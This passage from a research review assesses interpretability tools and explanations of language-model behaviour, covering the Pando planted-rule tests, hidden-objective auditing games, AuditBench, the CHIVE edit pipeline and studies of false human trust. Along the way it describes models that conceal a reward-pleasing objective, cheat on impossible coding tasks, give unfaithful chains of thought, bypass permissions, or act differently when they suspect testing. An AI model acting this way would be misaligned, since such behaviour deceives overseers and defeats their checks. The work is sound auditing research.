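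A false explanation lowered accuracy by only about two points, probably because GPT-5.1 could check it against the ten decisions. GPT-5.1 was still somewhat misled, since the rules it wrote mentioned the false fields more often than expected by chance. In this comparison, each agent got either an explanation or a tool's output, not both, so the results don't show how well a tool helps someone who has already read a false explanation, which is the situation auditors are most likely to face.

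RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with making accurate predictions. On four-field rules from models that gave no explanation, it scored 57 out of 100 for naming the correct fields, compared with 34 for the ten decisions alone, but its predictions were only 3.6 points more accurate. A four-field tree contains 15 tests, so even someone who knows which fields matter can't work out all the cut-offs from ten examples.

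Part of the gain may also come from making better use of the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and predicts by a vote among them. It uses no language model and no information from inside the model under study, yet it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions. These scores are about as good as the gradient method's, and the score in the false-explanation condition almost equals RelP's. The program has an advantage because it considers only small trees, and the rule is one. RelP still named the right fields more often than the program did, so it probably does extract some information from inside the models, but less than a comparison with GPT-5.1 alone would suggest.

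### Tools that describe the task instead of the rule

To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers looked at the 80 car-buying models that gave no explanation. They turned each tool's output into a score for each two-valued field, such as brand or condition. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the model's rule.

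| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Further variation due to being in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 33% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A good tool would give the condition field a high score when the model uses that field to decide and a low score when it doesn't. RelP mostly does this, but the logit lens tends to give the field a similar score either way.

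In one of the paper's examples, a model buys a car if the car is used. For a used white BMW, RelP scores condition highest, narrowly ahead of price (7.85 to 6.82). The autoencoder's features for the same car include some labelled as references to the BMW brand, car safety and the condition of items. These labels are reasonable descriptions of the text, but they don't show that condition decides the answer and brand doesn't. For the toy X-ray classifier, a tool like this would list lungs, ribs and a metal tag for every tagged patient, regardless of which one the model used.

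This diagnosis is convincing for the logit lens but less so for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' scores depend on how often the features' automatically written labels mention a field, and the labels of the features ranked by gradient almost never mention one. The features might contain information that the labels miss, as Heap and colleagues' "Stark" example suggests can happen. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma model, which had no planted rule. The analysis doesn't cover circuit tracing. In that test, GPT-5.1 had to read traces of up to about 200,000 tokens without the manual grouping and follow-up experiments that Lindsey and colleagues relied on.

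Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tried 78 versions of the investigating agent, and the best one was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP. More than 45 of its attempts, including several with autoencoder features, produced no improvement.

### The 2025 auditing game

An earlier and better-known test had a more encouraging result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the automatic grader used in its training and to conceal this objective. They then challenged teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools the teams used.

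Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that later played the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective 13% of the time by itself and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to finding the objective.

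The two results are easier to reconcile if the tools mostly describe what a model's activity is about. In the auditing game, nobody knew what to look for, so a feature about graders could give an investigator the right idea to test in other ways. In Pando, the agent already knows that the decision is about cars and which ten fields it might depend on. It only has to find out which fields matter, and a description of the topic doesn't help with that.

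But the auditing game doesn't remove the elicitation confounder, and later work suggests that this matters. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually wouldn't disclose, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best aid raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under study continued as plain text outside the chat format, and it didn't use the studied model's internals.

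One group of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. In the versions that were easiest to audit, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder was added, an improvement consistent with the auditing game. With a tool that generated varied openings, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was the right topic, but the agent still didn't work out what the model was doing.

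### How planting a rule changes the test

Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's gains carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. One worry is that planting makes a behaviour too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference in their internal activity revealed the subject even on unrelated text. For example, when the researchers amplified this difference in a model that had learned to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee". An agent that could see such differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than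 one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative because a tool that fails on a small model with a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. This argument holds only if planting the rule doesn't make some tools perform worse than they would on an ordinary model.

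In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way researchers plant a behaviour can greatly change the test result. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They trained another 96 models on text written by models with a quirk, a process called distillation.

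One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for distilled models whose teachers had learned by preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another, so no single correction would make results from different methods comparable.

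Mixing in unrelated text didn't reliably make quirks harder to find, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had reported. Across eight comparisons using the oracle, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

### Retraining the car-buying models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the original training had done some damage to the Pando models. The 80 car-buying models that gave no explanation scored 14% lower than the original Gemma on a test of general conversation. A grader could tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time (chance is 50%). They then used preference training to plant the same 80 rules in new models. These models followed their rules just as well, lost less of their general ability and wrote reasoning that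 the grader could identify only about 55% of the time.

Retraining made the logit lens more useful for some models. One three-field rule usually rejected BMWs. For the six BMWs that the model rejected, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times across layers before retraining and 64 times after. With the original model, GPT-5.1 usually identified price as the only field that mattered, and its predictions were 56% accurate. With the retrained model, GPT-5.1 usually identified both brand and price, and its accuracy rose to 76%.

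Across all 80 models, changes in general ability and naturalness accounted for about 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved or worsened. This correlation doesn't establish that the lens would beat the ten decisions on average with better-trained models. But it weakens the argument that Pando is an easy test, because damage from planting a rule may have hidden signals that the lens would otherwise have picked up. The corresponding relationship for the two gradient methods was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tools tested, so there is less reason to doubt their results.

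Wang and colleagues also found that half of the 20 two-field rules for buying cars depend on only one field, because a test has no effect when both of its branches lead to the same answer. Pando's scores for two-field rules therefore overstate how well the agents combine fields.

Results also vary between runs. In five runs on one model with a three-field rule, the RelP agent proposed five different rules, whose accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over hundreds of models can still reveal a gain of 3 to 5 points, but an auditor with one model would do better to run the agent several times and compare its answers.

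To make the setting more realistic, Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in a larger model that answers medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They trained it only on the answers, so nobody had taught it to explain or hide the bias. Across 163 versions of this model, auditors without access to its internal activity did much better when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). All three interpretability tools that the researchers tried helped auditors find the racial bias, but one, which pushes the model's activity towards honesty, made the age bias harder to find.

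## Explaining unplanned behaviour by editing the prompt

Planting a rule gives researchers a known answer, but it may also make a model unlike the ones people use. The alternative is to take a mistake that nobody planted and look for its cause by experiment. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, made one such mistake when a user asked it to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function that returns a random whole number:

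randomNum(max, min) = floor(r × max) + min

Here r is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. An AI investigator then renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, and only one of 30 new responses had the error. The investigator also tried other edits.

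| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names seem to mislead Gemma, mainly when both suggest the ends of a range. In most of the code Gemma learned from, a function with parameters called "max" and "min" presumably returns values between them. If so, the names are a cue like the metal tag in the toy X-ray example, and Gemma relies on them even when a comment explains the arithmetic.

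### Predicting what a model will do next

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets someone predict correctly what the model does when the input changes. For example, someone who believes that the names cause the error will expect renaming them "a" and "b" to fix it, while someone who blames the surrounding script will wrongly expect the error to disappear when the function stands alone. Schirris and colleagues held explanations for their tumour model to much the same standard.

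Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned the idea into a measurement for explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. For each explanation, the researchers had a language model write related questions, and kept the set C of questions for which the explanation implies an answer. They then calculated

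precision = share of questions in C where the model's answer matches the reader's expectation

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

Generality is necessary because an explanation could get perfect precision by covering only near-copies of the original question.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. GPT-4, for instance, answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork, but answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. Although the explanation is sensible and factually correct, it misleads anyone who uses it to predict GPT-4's answers. Across the test, precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

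A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since a reader might have predicted most of the answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models make predictions before and after seeing the explanation.

### How CHIVE finds causes

The randomNum investigation came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks published in August 2026 in *Would this change your answer?*. Its four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify.

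The pipeline runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response treats "max" as the top of the range. The question stays fixed so that every later measurement is of the same behaviour.

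Next, the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each response. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept cases with an average score of at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

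In one investigation, a model's chain of thought gave the wrong reason for its choice. The prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times. Its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

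A language model writes CHIVE's explanations, and the researchers expect many of them to be partly wrong, so they grade other methods only against the measured results of the experiments. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard anything in between. The gap is sensible because the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points when the rate is near one half.

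The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying. The researchers also filtered out claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity, or activations. The first was the activation oracle, which answers questions about activations and comes from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second, the natural-language autoencoder. It pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that rebuilds the activation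 from the description. The third tool was the sparse autoencoder.

All three had helped with models that researchers had trained to hide something. When a model gave hints about a secret word without writing it, activation oracles recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new autoencoder found a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing its training data. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time.

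In the CHIVE test, a predictor reads the original prompt and response and estimates the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors can also query one of the tools up to five times. The table shows how well three predictors did on the Gemma claims. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
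| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any predictor an advantage, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse.

The researchers tried to overturn this result by repeating the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. They varied the number of queries and the amount of text each query covered, but Opus's score stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its score with the transcript alone. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes overturned the result. There was room for improvement on the Qwen3-8B claims where the transcript-only predictor was unsure, since it scored 0.78 on them, but the tools didn't raise that score.

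### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour being explained, but they hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every position raised this to only 1.2%, so Opus's choice of where to look doesn't explain the low rate.

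Vaguer clues were more common. A judge found at least one in 47% of the true claims, but also in 30% of the false ones. The clues mostly repeated what was already in the transcript, so adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by 0.001.

This would explain why the same kinds of tool do better on models with planted secrets. A secret word appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but missing from the text. But the cause of an unplanned behaviour is often in the prompt, where it is hard to pick out from everything else. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the related concern that an oracle might answer a question well just by reconstructing the text around an activation and reading that. This gives no advantage in the CHIVE test, since every predictor already has the text.

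Sometimes a tool did improve the predictor's answer. When a user pasted in the output of a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code, Gemma mistook one odd expression, a by-product of decompiling, for a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the decompiler, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding output.

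In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested instead that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. That more plausible explanation misled the predictor that used the autoencoder, while the predictor without it identified the default and answered correctly.

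Errors of this kind are not surprising given how the autoencoder learns. If h is an activation, V the model that describes it and R the model that rebuilds it, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and nothing in that expression rewards a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions can contain false claims about the text, and recommend reading them for recurring themes.

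An independent experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how well an autoencoder can reconstruct activations from false descriptions. Before the main training, an autoencoder normally learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. The experimenters asked Claude for false guesses instead. The resulting autoencoder accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for a normal one, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Rudin's worry about imitations applies here too, since a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be false. The experiment used a small, older model, and even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. Descriptions from Anthropic's own autoencoder for a far larger model are more accurate, though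 mostly about themes and much less about details.

### Training a model to predict itself

The CHIVE researchers also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model its own response and one claim about it, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, while Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 claims from investigating itself.

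They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. In one test the user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, and in the other the prompt suggested an answer to an exam question. They asked each model whether its answer would change without the hint, and the table shows how often it said yes. A perfect model would say yes exactly when the hint had changed its answer.

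| Who answered | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

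The small model answered yes to everything before training. After training, it scored higher than Opus on the opinions, though it still overstated the influence of exam hints. The large model improved but still tended not to report any influence. On new CHIVE claims, including some from a different source of conversations, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus.

Nothing suggests that the models were introspecting. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. The simplest reading is that the models learned general facts about how a model of their kind behaves, which any outsider could learn too. Earlier studies of hints had mixed results on whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves, and one that used the same two models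 found that they do.

A yes-or-no answer about a given edit is of little practical use, because someone has to suspect the cause before asking. The researchers so also trained the models to explain their behaviour in full. When asked why it had given an answer, the large model became better at naming the hint when it had affected the answer and omitting it when it hadn't, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. The small model didn't improve. On ordinary prompts, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

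### Why hints may overstate success

Most earlier attempts to train more honest explanations used planted hints for both training and testing. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for writing a chain of thought from which a second model could predict the first model's answer to an altered question. They tried this method on hints and on more general changes, and got very different results for the two.

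When the alteration removed a hint, the gain was about 35 points. On one dataset, the second model's success at spotting that a hint had changed the answer rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms. When a user asked one trained model to agree that eating a husband's last donut was fine, the model wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". For general alterations, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, the gain was about 2 points.

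The two gains aren't on the same scale. The figure for general alterations is plain accuracy, while the one for hints is

√(share of real influences caught × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

which is very low for a model that hardly ever admits to using a hint, and so has a lot of room to rise. But the general score had room to rise as well, since roughly a quarter of the original chains of thought led to a wrong prediction. On two of the four datasets, even the small gain came from changes in the model's answers and not from better reasoning text.

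A hint is easy to explain because it is a single known cause, and the model only has to learn to mention it. The donut prompt contains one obvious candidate, whereas the animation script contains 50 lines of them. Hase and Potts call their hints "somewhat artificial" and found no transfer between the two settings. Even a small change to the hints reduced the improvement. When a hint argued against an option instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary hints.

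### Letting the explainer run experiments

The CHIVE researchers allowed only tools that read activations, because a tool that edits the prompt could run the experiment whose result is meant to be predicted, and one that alters activations could come close. The restriction rules out some of the most informative methods, including the feature-suppression experiments that supported the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. It also leaves the best possible score unknown, because some results may be unpredictable without running the edit.

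In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three models to play Crafter, a survival game, with different habits: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids fighting. A language model could run experiments before explaining the players' choices. To score an explanation, another language model derived five predictions from it about other cases, each stating a change to the game and the action that should follow. The benchmark then made each change and ran the player to see whether it took the predicted action.

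Explanations that the language model wrote from the output of standard tools such as SHAP scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 17% of their predictions came true. When the system split its draft into claims, tested the doubtful ones by editing the game, and dropped those that failed, 46% came true. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, 18% came true, so the improvement came from the experiments rather than the rewriting.

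Even so, more than half of the tested explanations' predictions were wrong. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, because each explanation determines its own test. An explanation that covers only a few simple behaviours the system has just tried out will probably get an easier test than one that describes the player's whole strategy. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test cases, as CHIVE has.

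They also found that predictions can be correct for the wrong reason. On familiar tabular datasets on loans, diabetes and reoffending, a language model with no access to the model it was explaining scored 0.74, higher than their own method's 0.70. It was probably relying on general knowledge of what predicts those outcomes. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the reoffending data and retrained the model being explained, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance.

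### When nobody can run the experiment

CHIVE's explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. The renaming experiment shows that the parameter names affect Gemma's behaviour, but it doesn't show how Gemma processes them internally.

A more serious limitation is that anyone able to run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by trying the edit. Interpretability tools are most valuable where that is impossible. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test only because it suspects it is being tested, but never writes down that suspicion. Researchers could try making the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to kill someone. In the forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test on which the tools could have helped, but says it does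 not test the strongest case for them.

Another defence is that the tools are for suggesting causes, which people then check in other ways. The CHIVE researchers looked at four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the case for using the tools to explain a single known behaviour, though they could still be useful for finding strange behaviour among thousands of transcripts.

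Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, for example to support the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* points out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed input. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in these reports don't compare the tools' findings with those of someone who only read the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

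## How explanations lead people to trust models they should not

Most people who read an explanation can't run experiments on the model, so they have to judge the model from the explanation. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how well people do this when a model's rule is simple and indefensible. Their model predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

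Each of the 83 participants read eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays. The first showed the profile, the prediction and a few facts about the model's origin, such as that computer scientists had developed it at a prestigious university. The second added statistics about the model's accuracy. The third also included charts of how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates. Every fact shown was true, but none revealed that the model used only race and gender.

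People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also gave it a higher trust score than people who saw the plainest display (25.3 against 16.8). On a seven-point scale of fairness across races, people who saw the plainest display rated the model 3.9 on average, and both other groups rated it 4.8.

Of the 28 people who saw the plainest display, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." Nobody fully identified the rule that drove the predictions, though three people, one from each group, identified part of it, for example by naming race and family income.

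That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because many rules fit eight predictions and no display stated the right one. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because they all judged the same model and those who had more to read about it trusted it more.

### Why 93.7% accuracy is unimpressive here

The two fuller displays reported that the model was 93.7% accurate, but not that 94.8% of candidates in this data passed. The model's accuracy sounds high to anyone who doesn't know the pass rate, but a model that predicted that every candidate would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

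The same two percentages show how badly the model treats the people it fails. It differs from passing everyone only in its predictions for Black men. It gains a correct prediction for each Black man who really failed, and loses one for each who passed. If F and P are the sizes of these two groups, as shares of all candidates, then

93.7% = 94.8% + F − P

so P is larger than F by 1.1% of all candidates. In a dataset of about 20,000 people, that means roughly 220 more Black men passed than failed. The model is therefore wrong about most of the people it fails. Its overall accuracy hardly reflects this, because Black men were a small share of the candidates. Reporting the accuracy for Black men separately would have given a figure below 50%.

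### Answers that readers couldn't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the explanations that language models write. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to answer hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

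There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| Explanation | All answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
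| Full chain of thought | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper calls the last column false trust, which it defines as

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted them by tossing a coin would score about 50%.

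Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased false trust. Their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Explanations made people accept more answers, but many of the additional ones were correct. With the full chain of thought, for example, people accepted almost the same number of wrong answers as without it, and many more correct ones. The researchers attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave them some useful information.

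The share of wrong answers accepted is closer to what most people mean by being misled. It was highest with the one-sided argument (58.0%) and lowest with the arguments for and against (46.9%). But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 7 points, and neither figure is clearly different from the 54.2% for no explanation.

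### Larger studies

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They chose factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants answered them with help from a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

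The pattern was much the same in the smaller study, where the one-sided argument raised acceptance by about 14 points for correct answers and 4 for wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

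Whether such explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right. In the figures from Kim and colleagues, explanations lead to 11 more right decisions for every 100 correct answers the model gives, and 4.6 more mistakes for every 100 wrong ones. These effects cancel out when the model is right about 30% of the time. Above that, explanations increase the number of right decisions overall, although a hospital might reasonably care more about the additional mistakes.

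Some studies did not find that explanations help more when the model is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but no style made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found no difference in how often people followed wrong advice across its explanation conditions.

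Explanations in words tend to make people more willing to follow a model's answers. The increase is usually small when the answers are wrong, and some studies can't distinguish it from zero.

### Trust in an answer and trust in how the model reached it

These larger studies measure whether people accept the right predictions, not whether they understand how the model works. Someone can accept a correct prediction and still misunderstand how the model made it. Suppose the bar-exam model predicts that a white woman with excellent grades passed. She probably did, so accepting the prediction is reasonable. But someone who concludes that the model used her grades is mistaken, and will be surprised when it predicts that a Black man with the same grades failed.

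Someone who asks a chatbot for one fact mostly needs to know whether the answer is true, but a court considering a model for thousands of defendants also needs to know what rule the model uses.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It used race and gender, which the students had named in an earlier survey as the features such a model should leave out. It ignored previous time in jail and missed court dates, which they had said it should consider. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations before answering.

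| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation citing race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation citing none of those four | 70% |
| An explanation citing jail time and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between one in ten and at least seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared.

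All three explanations matched the model's predictions more than 97% of the time, and the students knew these figures. Rudin had warned that an imitation could match a model's outputs while relying on different information, and here the high match rate did not protect readers. People can make explanations misleading on purpose, and a reader who sees only the explanation is unlikely to notice.

### Taking a plausible account for a faithful one

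A reader usually can't compare an explanation with the model's computation, so a convincing account is easily taken for an accurate one. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For the one-sided arguments, 83.0% of responses were yes, compared with 64.0% for the summaries and 56.5% for the full chains of thought. But DeepSeek-R1 had not written those arguments. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written them afterwards to justify R1's answers. The explanation that people found most informative about R1's reasoning was therefore the one with the least connection to it. (The chain of thought may also have been unfaithful, but R1 did at least produce it before answering.)

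People also misjudge which parts of a chain of thought matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people chains of thought for simple maths problems. For a given sentence, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed before the model continued. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

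In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depends on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts to discuss what to find first. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, seems a more obvious source, but removing it makes no difference, probably because the number is still in the question.

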